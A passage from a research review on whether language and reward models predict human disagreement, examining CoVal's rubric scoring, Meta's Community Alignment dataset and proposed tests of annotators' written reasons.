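The results for individual models suggest a narrower conclusion: RLVR reasoning was worse than step-by-step prompting but roughly as good as no reasoning. On contested items, RLVR models won about a fifth of comparisons with RLHF models prompted to reason step by step, and about half of comparisons with RLHF models that answered immediately. These results reproduce the 18% exactly if an RLVR model is counted as winning only when it beats its RLHF counterpart both with and without reasoning. Under that rule, if all three approaches were equally good, each would win a third of the time, not half.

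Of the five RLVR models, only R1 was trained with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. DeepSeek made the four smaller models by training other open models to imitate R1's output. On contested items, R1 was closer to the human shares than V3 with step-by-step reasoning in six of their ten comparisons. Much of the harm to predicting disagreement may therefore come from imitating R1's reasoning rather than from learning with verifiable rewards.

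The contested items also reward caution. The real shares all lie between a third and two thirds, so a program that always answers 50% can't be off by more than 17 points. On HelpSteer2, which has at most five votes per pair, it can't be off by more than 10. The averages over the five model sizes were:

| Approach | Distance on contested HelpSteer2 pairs, no examples | With five examples |
|---|---|---|
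| RLHF, no reasoning | 0.233 | 0.284 |
| RLHF, step-by-step reasoning | 0.207 | 0.279 |
| RLVR | 0.222 | 0.286 |
| Always 50% | at most 0.10 | at most 0.10 |

These averages come from the results for each model, because the paper's summary table appears to swap the no-example figures for HelpSteer2 and hate speech. The best single result from these prompted models was 0.170, so none beat the constant answer. An RLHF model might do well here simply because its predictions are less extreme. In the predictions Ni and colleagues read, V3's were usually closer to an even split than R1's.

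A small language model trained on human votes shows the same problem. Its distance on the contested pairs was only 0.094, but its variance correlation on random pairs was 0.003. It had apparently learned to predict values near 50% without learning which pairs divide people.

Variance correlation is therefore the better test, because a model can't score well by predicting disagreement on every item. On random HelpSteer2 pairs without examples, the average correlation was 0.143 for RLHF models without reasoning, 0.177 for RLHF models with reasoning and 0.136 for RLVR models. The pattern extends to preference pairs, though the differences are small. All three correlations are low, whereas the same approaches reached 0.36 to 0.37 on hate speech. Step-by-step reasoning seems to help models find contested preferences slightly better, but most still go undetected.

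### Contrary results on inference tasks

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a more favourable result for reasoning models. They tested seven such models on three parts of ChaosNLI, where each item has 100 votes, and compared each model's predicted vote shares before and after it reasoned. Reasoning brought the predictions closer to the human vote shares in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and part. On one part, the predictions improved for six of the seven models even though accuracy on the majority label fell for five.

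The part of ChaosNLI most like preference data asks which of two hypotheses better explains some observations. On this part, reasoning improved all seven models' predictions of the share of annotators choosing each hypothesis. It also improved their accuracy on the majority label, so these results don't show whether the models got better at predicting disagreement or just at predicting the majority's answer.

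The two experiments use different baselines. Ni and colleagues compared models with different training, while Chen and colleagues compared each model's results with and without reasoning. A model that normally reasons first may do unusually badly when it has to answer at once, which would make reasoning look more useful than it is. Chen and colleagues also read the shares from the probabilities each model gave to the answer options, whereas Ni and colleagues mainly asked for a percentage.

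Chen and colleagues then gave one model's reasoning to another. On one part of ChaosNLI, the choice of reasoning text accounted for over 99% of the variation in accuracy, but only 9% of the variation in distance from the human shares. The model that read the text accounted for 83% of the variation in distance. They conclude that reasoning determines the top answer but has little effect on the rest of the distribution. But these percentages only describe differences between combinations of model and text. If every text moved a model equally close to the human shares, the choice of text would explain none of the variation, even if reasoning helped a lot.

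*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning had almost no effect on how well models predicted groups' answers to questions from 20 datasets. On its scale, 0 is no better than giving every answer the same share and 100 is perfect. With more reasoning, o4-mini's score rose from 27.8 to 29.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 40.8 to 39.5. Step-by-step prompting lowered GPT-4.1's score from 34.6 to 33.1 and hardly affected DeepSeek-V3's. The benefit that Ni and colleagues found for RLHF models therefore does not hold in general.

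RLHF models are not a neutral baseline either. Across 13 pairs of models, Hu and colleagues found that instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, improved predictions on questions where people mostly agreed and worsened them where people were most divided. They calculated the raw models' predicted share for each answer from the models' probabilities but asked the tuned models to state theirs, so this difference in method could explain some of the result. Still, both kinds of training that Ni and colleagues compared may have made models worse at predicting disagreement.

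The effect of reasoning depends on the model, the task and how the researcher obtains the shares, so the evidence so far doesn't support a general rule that it helps or harms. The models in these three experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Why annotators' reasons might work differently

Unlike an annotator's written reason, a model's reasoning about a pair adds no information about the people who voted. The poor results for RLVR models are therefore not an argument against collecting written reasons from annotators.

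Model-written reasoning also can't easily replace the reasons annotators give. Wang and colleagues tested 19 language models, and even the best recovered only about 40% of the annotators' reasons. In one example, an annotator preferred the second of two advertisements but noted that it left out a phrase the user had asked for. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the same advertisement but mentioned none of the annotator's four points. The annotator's note about the missing phrase gives a reason to choose the first advertisement, and someone else might have found that reason decisive.

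Training can still fail to use this information. Wang and colleagues had human reasons but rewarded the model only when it reached the recorded verdict, so a model could learn the annotator's objection to the winning advertisement without learning when that objection would change someone's choice. Annotators' explanations also brought only small and uneven gains in LeWiDi-2025, which shows that a model needs more than people's own reasons. It must be able to connect a reason to the person who gave it and apply it to that person's next choice.

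## CoVal: preference scores built from participants' written criteria

For CoVal, a dataset that OpenAI released in January 2026, participants each ranked chatbot answers to up to 20 prompts, explained their choices and indicated how important specific criteria were. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) combined the criteria into a score for each answer and tested whether the score predicted how people would rank new answers. Like an ordinary reward model, this method gives an answer the same score for everyone. The minority on each pair of answers is therefore anyone who prefers the one that the crowd ranks lower.

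### Collecting the criteria

The participants came from an earlier project, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries judged answers to value-laden questions, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. About a third of them lived in the US, and all of them could read English. OpenAI compared their preferences with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, by having GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

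OpenAI changed parts of the Spec as a result, but it focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to future research. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still describes collective alignment as a form of public feedback OpenAI is investing in, so the way the company pools opinions could affect how its chatbots behave by default.

For each prompt, participants ranked four answers. A language model had generated different views of the ideal answer and written answers to suit them, so participants could often choose one that took a side. They then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant an answer should meet the criterion, a negative one meant it should not, and the size of the rating showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria, which nobody else saw.

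Language-model classifiers then removed criteria that were unclear, contradictory, too subjective or irrelevant. This may also have removed some unusual views, especially from people who struggled to express them in English. About 15,000 criteria remained for 986 prompts, or 15.4 per prompt. Only six per prompt were ready-made, so more than half of the criteria were rated only by the person who wrote them.

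### One prompt, two rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for marking an answer, and CoVal has two for each prompt. CoVal-full keeps all the usable criteria, including conflicting ones, with their ratings. CoVal-core keeps at most four. Hitzig and colleagues made it by using a language model and human reviewers to turn negative criteria into positive ones and merge criteria that made the same point. They then aimed to select the criteria with the highest average ratings that were compatible with each other.

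In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The full rubric has nine criteria, paraphrased here.

| Criterion in the full rubric | Average rating | In the core rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Warn about the legal risks of discrimination | Positive | Yes |
| Avoid endorsing sexist stereotypes | Positive | Yes, as "challenge" them |
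| Mention the business advantages of women leaders | Positive | Yes |
| Encourage job adverts aimed only at men | Negative | Yes, reversed |
| State a clear moral objection | Positive | No |
| Keep a neutral, non-judgmental tone | Positive | No |
| Give examples of successful women leaders | Positive | No |
| Tell the user to pay men more | Negative | No |
| Help as long as the advice is legal | Negative | No |

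Participants on average wanted both a moral objection and a non-judgmental tone, which are hard to combine. The core rubric includes neither, so a developer who reads only that version will not see the tension. For a prompt about polygyny in rural Senegal, the core rubric also omits two criteria from the full rubric that are in tension. One is to include relevant Islamic context, and the other is to avoid religious commentary unless the user requests it.

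A participant wrote the criterion about job adverts, so only that participant rated it, yet it became one of the four in the core rubric. Selection by average rating can favour such criteria, because one person's 10 is higher than almost any average over 16 people. Hitzig and colleagues adjusted the ratings when they merged similar criteria, but they don't explain how, or say whether a criterion needed more than one supporter. Few people would object to the criterion about job adverts, but a more eccentric one could be selected in the same way.

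### Where a minority criterion loses weight

To score an answer with the full rubric, Hitzig and colleagues add up the contributions of the criteria it meets:

contribution = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

score = sum of contributions from the criteria met / highest achievable sum

Averaging is the first step at which a minority can lose influence. Suppose 16 people rate the criterion "take a clear position". Twelve mildly dislike it and give it −3, while four strongly want it and give it 9. The average is (12 × −3 + 4 × 9) / 16 = 0, so the criterion has no effect on the score, although nobody was indifferent. If the twelve had given it −4, the average would be negative, and an answer would lose points for taking the clear position the other four wanted.

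The number of raters matters less than their average rating. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so a criterion rated by 16 people counts twice as much as one with the same average from a single person. Someone who writes a criterion and rates it 10 adds as much to the score as 16 people who give a ready-made criterion an average of 5. If the formula added up all the ratings, the 16 people would count eight times as much as the author.

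However, the full rubric doesn't merge duplicates, so popular points can count several times. At least four of the 13 criteria for the question about basic income reward data, examples or evidence from places that have tried it. An answer that describes one foreign trial in detail could collect points for all four, whereas an unusual request that only one participant wrote counts once.

Removing conflicting criteria can then eliminate a minority criterion. Suppose 16 people give "present both sides" an average rating of 6, for a contribution of 12, and one person writes "end with a recommendation" and rates it 5, for a contribution of 5. If these are the only criteria, an answer that meets only the first scores 12/17, or 71%, and one that meets only the second scores 29%. If the core rubric treats the two as incompatible and keeps the more popular one, the scores become 100% and 0%.

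The core score is the share of the remaining criteria that an answer meets, with each criterion weighted equally. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) argues that equal weights can put a worse answer ahead of a better one, because some criteria are essential and others concern only formatting or tone. It proposes estimating the weights from the prompt and the rubric so that the scores rank answers as people do. But these weights are also the same for everyone, so they could better match the crowd's rankings without helping to predict the rankings of people who disagree with the crowd.

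Choosing a single winner causes a further loss, which *Hidden Consensus* (2026) calls preference-validity compression. People often find several answers acceptable, but a system that picks the one with the highest average acceptability treats the others as failures. Suppose 11 of 16 people accept answer A, and 10 accept answer B, including all five who reject A. A wins by one vote, so five people get an answer they consider unacceptable. *Hidden Consensus* argues that popularity and validity need separate measures, but it doesn't claim that every less popular answer is valid.

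All these scores also depend on correct judgements of whether an answer meets each criterion, and one published judgement is doubtful. In that example, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. One core criterion is that the model should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally and socially legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many religious parents would reject that criterion, so it is a good example of a dominant view in a core rubric. GPT-5-Chat got the point for it, although its answer never makes that affirmation and leaves a blank for the parent to fill in the family's belief. Hitzig and colleagues don't report how accurate these judgements were.

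### Individuals and the crowd

In a second study, 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. Hitzig and colleagues took the crowd's favourite answer to each prompt and had a language model produce two rewrites, one to incorporate up to three criteria from the full rubric and the other only to make the answer clearer and more helpful. Participants ranked the original and both rewrites.

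Excluding ties in either, the score matched a participant's preference between two answers a little over 60% of the time. This held for both rubrics and for both returning and new participants. Hitzig and colleagues averaged each answer's position across participants to get a single crowd ranking, which is equivalent to the Borda count. The full score put 75% of pairs in the same order as the crowd ranking, and the core score 76%.

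The second pair of figures is higher because pooling removes disagreement. If 60% of people prefer answer A, a score that picks A agrees with 60% of individuals and fully agrees with the majority. CoVal's scores don't always pick the majority's favourite. If every pair split 70/30 and the score matched the majority on 75% of pairs, it would match individual preferences 60% of the time.

| Whose choices | Share of all choices | Predicted correctly |
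|---|---|---|
| The majority's | 70% | 75% |
| The dissenters' | 30% | 25% |
| Everyone's | 100% | 60% |

This reproduces both of CoVal's main results, though the real splits will vary from pair to pair. If the score matched the crowd on every pair, its accuracy would rise to 70% for individuals but fall to zero for dissenters. The improvement would then come entirely from fitting the majority view.

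The 60% would be easier to interpret alongside how often participants agreed with each other. Hitzig and colleagues calculated this but show it only as a dotted line on a chart, with no number in the text. On a pair that splits 70/30, two randomly chosen people agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A score with 60% accuracy would therefore predict a person's choice slightly better than another person's choice would, but well below the 70% that the best single ranking could reach.

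A model can match people's choices more often than two people agree with each other, because two people can disagree when either of them is in the minority. If every pair of options split people 83/17, two people would agree about 72% of the time, but a model that always picked the more popular option would match 83% of their choices. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts compare each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which the paper treats as a practical upper bound on accuracy. Its rubric-based model reached 65.68%, but may have more room to improve than that bound suggests.

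### An easier test

The 75% may also overstate how well the scores predict people's preferences. On the original four answers, the full score matched the crowd's order on only 61% of pairs and the core score on 58%, even though participants wrote and rated the criteria after seeing those answers. Hitzig and colleagues say the two studies are hard to compare because the original answers had a wider range of scores. But they also found that larger score gaps predict people's choices better, so the wider range should have made the original answers easier to rank.

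The rewriting could explain the improvement. One of the three new answers was written to meet the criteria, so it would usually have a high score. If people preferred rewritten answers, or longer ones, the score would predict their choices even if the criteria didn't matter to them. The best test is the comparison between the two rewrites, since only one of them used the rubric. Hitzig and colleagues report averages over all three pairs and give no separate result for that pair. They also don't compare the score with a simple rule such as always choosing the longer answer.

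On the original answers, GPT-5 Thinking's rankings agreed with participants about 80% of the time, so OpenAI's own rules may have predicted people's preferences better than the participants' criteria did. OpenAI doesn't define this measure of agreement, so the 80% may not be comparable with the 61%. The model had also learned from human preference data before it applied the Spec, which could explain some of its success.

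### Why the full and core scores did equally well

Hitzig and colleagues take the near-equal results as a sign that the core rubric preserves most of the useful information in the full one. They also acknowledge that the core rubric often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives in the participant pool. Both claims can be true when the task is to predict the crowd's ranking, because the dominant criteria may be enough for that. The criteria missing from the core rubric could still help predict the rankings of the people who hold them.

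The full score is not a fair test of those criteria either, because it keeps minority criteria in its list but averages their ratings before scoring. In the earlier example, the four people who strongly wanted a clear position have no more influence on the full score than on a core score that omits their criterion. Comparing the two scores therefore shows the effect of shortening a list whose ratings have already been averaged.

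The new answers also gave the scores little opportunity to differ. All three answers to each prompt were versions of the crowd's favourite, so someone who had wanted a different position had to choose between variants of an answer they disliked. The full and core scores ordered about 90% of pairs the same way, so they differed on only about 42 of the 420 pairs (140 prompts with three pairs each). The core score's lead of one percentage point amounts to about four pairs, which is well within the range of chance. On the original answers, which represented a wider range of views, the full score was three points ahead, although this was also a comparison with the pooled crowd.

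Ties make the results for individuals even harder to compare. A core rubric with four equally weighted criteria has only five possible scores, so two similar answers will often tie. Hitzig and colleagues left out tied pairs when they calculated how often the score predicted individuals' choices. The accuracies of the core and full scores may therefore come from quite different sets of pairs, because many close pairs could tie on the core score but not on the full score.

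### The missing breakdown by group

Hitzig and colleagues recommend reporting results for subgroups when opinions are split, but they report none by country, age, gender or any other demographic group. They compare only returning and new participants. The scores are similarly accurate for both groups, which shows that they also work for people who didn't help write the criteria, but not that they work equally well for Kenyans and Americans, or for older and younger people.

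Others could do some of this with the released data. The files contain 18,384 completed assessments from 1,012 participants, along with each participant's age band, gender, education and country of residence. In each assessment, the participant ranked the four original answers twice, first by personal preference and then by what would be best for the world, and wrote a reason for each ranking. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have used these files to measure how well the CoVal scores predict minority views.

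A researcher could first reanalyze the data by calculating how accurately the scores predict the original rankings in each group. For each participant, the researcher would recalculate the average ratings without that person's own, so that no one's ratings contributed to the scores used to predict their rankings. Participants judged different prompts, so the researcher would also have to compare groups on the same prompts. This would show whether the scores fit some groups worse than others, and accuracy on the dissent subset would show how the scores fail within each group.

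Building a separate rubric for each country would be much harder. Each prompt has criteria from 16.7 participants on average. With 362 participants in the US, 142 in Mexico and 23 in Kenya, an average prompt would have about six from the US and two from Mexico, and fewer than four prompts in ten would have any from Kenya. A rubric for a small group would mostly reflect one person's opinions.

Predicting individuals would make better use of the data. *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of people's judgements about AI harm, found that aligning a model with individual annotators consistently worked better than aligning it with averaged ratings. When a prompt had only 10 or 20 examples of someone's ratings, choosing the ones most similar to the new item also helped. This matters for CoVal because its participants averaged about 18 assessments each. A researcher who still wanted groups could use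 the clustering method from *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, which doesn't require people to have rated the same items.

To test whether written reasons help predict dissenters' choices, a researcher could use each participant's rankings and reasons on most prompts to predict their rankings on the rest. The researcher would need to apply the controls described earlier and withhold the reasons given for the rankings being predicted, since many of them name the preferred answer. Four answers make six pairs, so the 18,384 assessments contain about 110,000 pairwise choices based on personal preference. If 30% of those choices went against the crowd, there would be about 33,000 dissenting choices before removing ties, compared with perhaps 40 dissenting labels in the VariErr NLI test set. Because these choices would come from only about 1,000 people, the uncertainty would be larger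 than for 33,000 independent choices.

The second study allows the most direct test of what is lost by averaging participants' ratings. Its 685 returning participants ranked new answers to prompts for which they had already rated the criteria. A researcher could score those answers with each person's own ratings and with the crowd's averages, then compare how well the two scores predict that person's choices on pairs where they disagreed with the crowd. If the personal scores predicted those choices better without losing accuracy elsewhere, the ratings would contain information about dissent that CoVal's pooled scores omit. The released files appear to contain only the original rankings, so OpenAI would have to run this test or publish the new rankings.

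## Community Alignment: the data for a direct test of written reasons

Meta's Community Alignment dataset combines choices between chatbot answers, many annotators on the same prompt, a long record for each person, and written explanations. None of the earlier datasets has all four. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *Diverging Preferences*, describe the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, two thirds of them in languages other than English. Annotators explained 44% of their choices. The 2025 version of the paper gives a lower figure of almost 200,000 comparisons because Meta ran a second round of collection that autumn to reach groups missing from the first.

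In each comparison, the annotator picks one of four answers. A conversation has two to four comparisons, one per turn, and the median annotator completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons. The first prompt in each conversation is either ready-made or written by the annotator, and the annotator writes all the later ones.

The 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged have usable soft labels. Only 1,146 ready-made prompts existed in English before translation, so the 2,582 must include each language version as a separate prompt. A soft label therefore usually describes the annotators of one country. The researchers kept politics, health and hate speech out of the ready-made prompts, but invited annotators to write their own about religion, family or politics. As a result, many of the most divisive conversations have only one annotator, and it is impossible to tell whether that person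 held a minority view.

### Answers that nobody could choose

Annotators can only choose from the answers they are shown. Developers usually produce these by sampling one or more chatbots several times. If none of the answers suits a group, the data will not show what that group wanted.

Zhang and colleagues studied this using two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, family and authority, to secular-rational values. The second runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as individual autonomy and tolerance of diversity.

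The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of the five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for a wedding toast, with four answers to each. One was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B, two represented opposite ends of a value dimension and one was balanced. People's choices varied widely along both dimensions in every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. These answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

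The survey probably exaggerates how much people differ. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned these two dimensions, or seven each if evenly divided. The main analysis leaves out every prompt on which the person chose the default answer, which Americans did 61% of the time. A typical American's position on each dimension is therefore estimated from about three choices, and someone who chose at random could easily end up near either extreme. The 61% also shows that the default answer suits many people, but the others lose out if all four answers resemble it.

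Such sets are common. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a set of four answers contained at least one that expressed a given value, and averaged the results over models.

| Value expressed by at least one answer | Usual sampling | Negatively correlated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% |
| Survival | 30% | 53% |

Community Alignment uses negatively correlated sampling, in which the model writes four answers at once. The prompt tells the model to represent diverse values without naming any, so including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. In the usual method, the model writes each answer independently, and making its choice of words more random did not reliably produce a wider range of values. Community Alignment also adds one default answer to each first turn.

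Accuracy can't reveal that an answer is missing. Suppose a person picks the traditional answer whenever there is one, and a model never predicts this but is right about all the person's other choices. The model's accuracy for this person is 85% with usual sampling, where only 15% of the sets contain a traditional answer, and 40% with negatively correlated sampling, although neither the person nor the model has changed. The per-group scores on PRISM described earlier have this limitation, because PRISM's first answers came from 21 models sampled in the usual way. Community Alignment only reduces the problem, because many of its sets probably still lack a traditional or survival answer.

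### Training on a wider choice of answers

To see whether missing answers also affect training, Zhang and colleagues took 5,463 prompts from PRISM and made three versions of the data. One had answers from a single model sampled in the usual way, another had PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third had negatively correlated answers from a single model. GPT-4o then chose the answer in each set that best expressed one of the four values, and the researchers trained chatbots on these choices. The win rate is how often GPT-4o judged that a trained chatbot expressed the value better than the original did, so 50% means training made no difference. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimisation.

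| Value to learn | One model, usual sampling | 21 models, usual sampling | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Negatively correlated answers gave the highest win rate in 31 of 32 comparisons across all the values, training methods and model sizes. Zhang and colleagues say that fine-tuning on these answers raised win rates to around 70–90%, but the range for secular-rational values was 55–70%.

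The experiment shows that a training method can't learn a preference from answers that barely differ in the relevant respect, even when the labels follow that preference consistently. It does not show that the trained chatbots satisfied real people with traditional values, because GPT-4o both supplied the labels and judged the results. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for negatively correlated sampling is weaker than their evidence against the usual method, because they tested only these four values.

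### What models have learned from the choices alone

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have trained a preference model on the Community Alignment explanations, or to have reported accuracy on the dataset's dissenting choices. The closest work uses the choices alone. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, fitted a reward model in which each person's score for an answer has a shared part and an individual part:

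reward for person u = features of the answer × (shared weights + u's own weights)

The study used 200 people who had judged prompts in English. An off-the-shelf reward model correctly ranked 64% of held-out pairs, and the study's own model ranked 67%, or 70.5% in a separate run. Removing everyone's individual weights changed the accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, so the gain came from the part of the model that is the same for everyone. For 60 new people, learning individual weights from five pairs per person reduced accuracy by 1.2 points.

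The method can detect strong individual differences. When simulated users had opposing tastes, a user's own weights predicted their choices about 40 points better than another user's weights did. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss weaker tastes, or tastes that its answer features don't capture.

Collecting more choices from each person may not help either. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models of individual annotators are more accurate for people who tend to agree with others, but found no significant benefit from more training annotations per person. Written reasons might supply information that the choices lack. *From Weights to Words* (2026) found that natural-language feedback could improve models of individual preferences beyond what they learned from choices, though an overall improvement could still come from fitting the majority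 view better.

### Explanations on request

In Community Alignment, Meta requested explanations instead of relying on volunteers, who might mostly have been people with strong opinions or time to spare. Every annotator first had to justify each choice in ten training tasks. In the main phase, Meta asked for reasons on 28% of annotations but doesn't say in the paper how it selected those annotations.

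The overall figure of 44% suggests that the dataset includes some of the training tasks. Explained choices would then come disproportionately from people's first few hours, when they were still learning the task and knew that someone was checking their work. A researcher who simply compared explained choices with unexplained ones could mistake the effect of experience for an effect of reasons.

Selection affects who is in the dataset more than which annotators explain their choices. Annotators had to write their explanations in English so that staff could audit them, even if they had judged the answers in Hindi or Portuguese. Meta therefore required everyone to know some English, and it removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations or seemed to have used AI to write them. In total, it removed more than 350 people for failing quality checks. Someone with unusual views and weak English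 could therefore be excluded, leaving both their choices and their reasons out of the dataset. In the Indian sample, 82% had completed post-secondary education. The subsets that Meta balanced by age, gender and ethnicity are not balanced by education.

This limits what any test on the dataset can show about people who struggle to explain themselves in English. A new data collection could ask for reasons on a random sample of choices, let people write in their own language, and keep the choices of people whose explanations were poor.

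### Four versions of the same model

A direct test of written reasons would train one model in four ways on the same choices.

| Version | Reasons used in training |
|---|---|
| No reasons | None |
| True reasons | Each annotator's own |
| Shuffled reasons | The same texts, credited to the wrong annotators |
| Majority reasons | Only those supporting the most popular answer |

The model needs to know who is choosing, so it could have an embedding for each annotator, as in jury learning. It would learn from both the choices and the reasons:

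loss = −log P(choice, given the prompt, answers and annotator) − γ log P(reason, given the prompt, answers, choice and annotator)

This adapts the loss that Just and colleagues used, which Zhang and colleagues mention as a way to use their explanations. The first term trains the model to predict the choice, and the second, weighted by γ as before, trains it to predict the words of the reason. Both terms adjust the same annotator embedding. If an annotator writes that an answer lectures the reader, the second term can move their embedding towards those of other people who dislike being lectured, which would then change the model's predictions of that annotator's later choices. At test time, the model receives no reasons and predicts only the choice, so label leakage can't occur.

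When shuffling the reasons, it is better to leave each one with its original prompt and choice but credit it to another person in the second term. The model can then still learn which features of answers people mention, but not who mentioned them. If the reasons were moved to other prompts, they would no longer make sense, and any version of the model would learn more from reasons that do.

Each annotator's substitute reasons should all come from one other person in the same country. If they came from many people, the true reasons would also have the advantage of a consistent style. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that annotators in VariErr NLI had recognisable styles of explanation. One wrote long explanations full of context, while another wrote fragments such as "irrelevant".

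The version with majority reasons tests whether the dissenters' own explanations matter. Most prompts in the dataset have only one annotator and therefore no majority, so for those the researcher could treat the answer that an ordinary reward model scores highest as the popular one. The majority-reasons version also has less text to learn from, so the researcher should train an extra copy of the true-reasons model with the same number of reasons deleted at random.

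All versions could train on most of the dataset, with about 65 choices and 28 reasons per person on average. Each test prompt should have at least ten annotators, and the researcher should remove all translations of the test prompts and any later turns of the same conversations from the training data.

Checking the files for accidental clues would also be worthwhile. Eldagla and colleagues found that the published code for an earlier method stored the preferred answers as plain text and the rejected ones as lists with brackets. The model reached about 98% accuracy by recognising the brackets, and its accuracy fell to about 59% once they corrected the format.

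### Scoring the dissenters separately

For each test choice, the researcher would find the most popular answer among the other annotators. If the person also chose it, the model has to rank it above the runner-up. If the person chose a different answer, the model has to rank that answer above the popular one. Each choice supplies one pair, and the pairs where the person chose a different answer form the dissent subset. Because a favourite can have only four votes when ten are spread over four answers, the researcher should also report results separately for prompts with a clear favourite.

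Suppose 60% of the test choices match the favourite. The next table shows two invented sets of results, written as "accuracy on majority choices / accuracy on dissenting choices".

| Version | Majority-view fitting | Learning about individuals |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 75% / 35% | 75% / 35% |
| True reasons | 80% / 35% | 75% / 42% |
| Shuffled reasons | 80% / 35% | 75% / 35% |
| Majority reasons | 80% / 35% | 75% / 35% |

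True reasons raise overall accuracy from 59% to about 62% in both columns. In the first column, the model improves only at predicting popular choices, and it improves just as much when reasons are credited to the wrong people or when dissenters' reasons are left out. That would be clear evidence that the model is fitting the majority view, and the evidence would be stronger if accuracy on dissenting choices fell. In the second column, the model improves only on dissenting choices, and the gain disappears without information about who wrote which reason.

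Real results may well be harder to interpret. If true and shuffled reasons both helped the model predict dissenting choices, it would probably have learned something general, such as that some people object to being lectured, without learning which people do. If true reasons beat shuffled reasons but not the version with no reasons, shuffling may have made predictions worse by attaching false information to people.

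A model could also score better on the dissent subset by giving unpopular answers a higher probability for everyone. One way to detect this is to take two people who judged the same prompt, one who chose the popular answer and one who didn't, and check whether the model gives the dissenter's answer a higher probability for the dissenter than for the other person. A model that ignores who is choosing would score 50%, the same as guessing, even if it favors unpopular answers.

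The researcher should also average the predictions for everyone who judged a prompt and compare the average with the soft label, correcting for the noise in ten votes. If the reasons improve this match but not the predictions for dissenters, the model predicts how many people will disagree better than before, but not which people. The researcher can also calculate each score by country, age, gender and political orientation, all of which Meta recorded. These groups are minorities in a different sense from the dissenters on a prompt, and reasons could improve predictions for only one of the two kinds of minority.

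### How many choices the test needs

Suppose reasons raise accuracy from 60% to 65%, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each model predicts a separate set of independent choices, the number needed per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.65, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2275) / 0.0025, or about 1,470 choices. A rise from 35% to 40%, which may be more realistic for dissenters, needs the same number because p(1 − p) is the same for 35% as for 65%, and for 40% as for 60%.

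If the model misjudges someone, it will probably be wrong about several of their choices, so its successes on one person's choices are correlated. With m choices per person and a correlation of ρ, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Ten choices per person and a correlation of 0.05 raise it by 45%, to about 2,130. The model's successes on the same prompt are also correlated, perhaps more strongly, since everyone who picked the same answer gives it nearly the same problem.

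Testing both models on the same choices reduces the number needed, because only the choices that exactly one model gets right affect the comparison. If only the model with reasons is right on 12.5% of the choices, and only the model without them is right on another 7.5%, the difference is still five points, but about 630 independent choices are enough to detect it.

The gain could easily be smaller than five points, as it was when He and colleagues gave language models annotators' spoken explanations. Detecting a rise from 60% to 62% would take about 9,300 choices per model if each model were tested on a separate set.

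Community Alignment has at least 25,820 choices on the prompts with ten or more annotators. If 40% of them go against the favourite, about 10,300 are dissenting choices. Holding out a fifth of the prompts would leave about 2,070 of these for testing, or only about 410 per country. To test on all of them, the researcher could divide the prompts into five parts and train each version five times, holding out a different part each time. The test could then probably detect a five-point gain for dissenters in each country, but not a two-point gain.

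These calculations account only for uncertainty from the choice of test items. Eldagla and colleagues found that changing only the random starting values moved a model's accuracy by about three points in either direction. A single run of each version could therefore produce a five-point difference by chance, so the researcher should train every version several times, using the same set of starting values for each.

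A statistically insignificant result would not prove that reasons fail to help dissenters. To conclude that the model is only fitting the majority view, the researcher would need a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out any worthwhile gain on dissenting choices, and a clearly larger gain on majority choices.

### Separating dissent from error

Some of the dissenting choices will be mistakes. Meta's attention tests, in which only one of the four answers was related to the prompt, give a rough idea of how often annotators are careless. A group of 500 annotators had to pass at least 85% of these tests before moving on from training, so Meta was prepared to accept a failure rate of up to 15%. It removed individuals who failed twice or more, so the rate of careless answers in the main phase should be lower.

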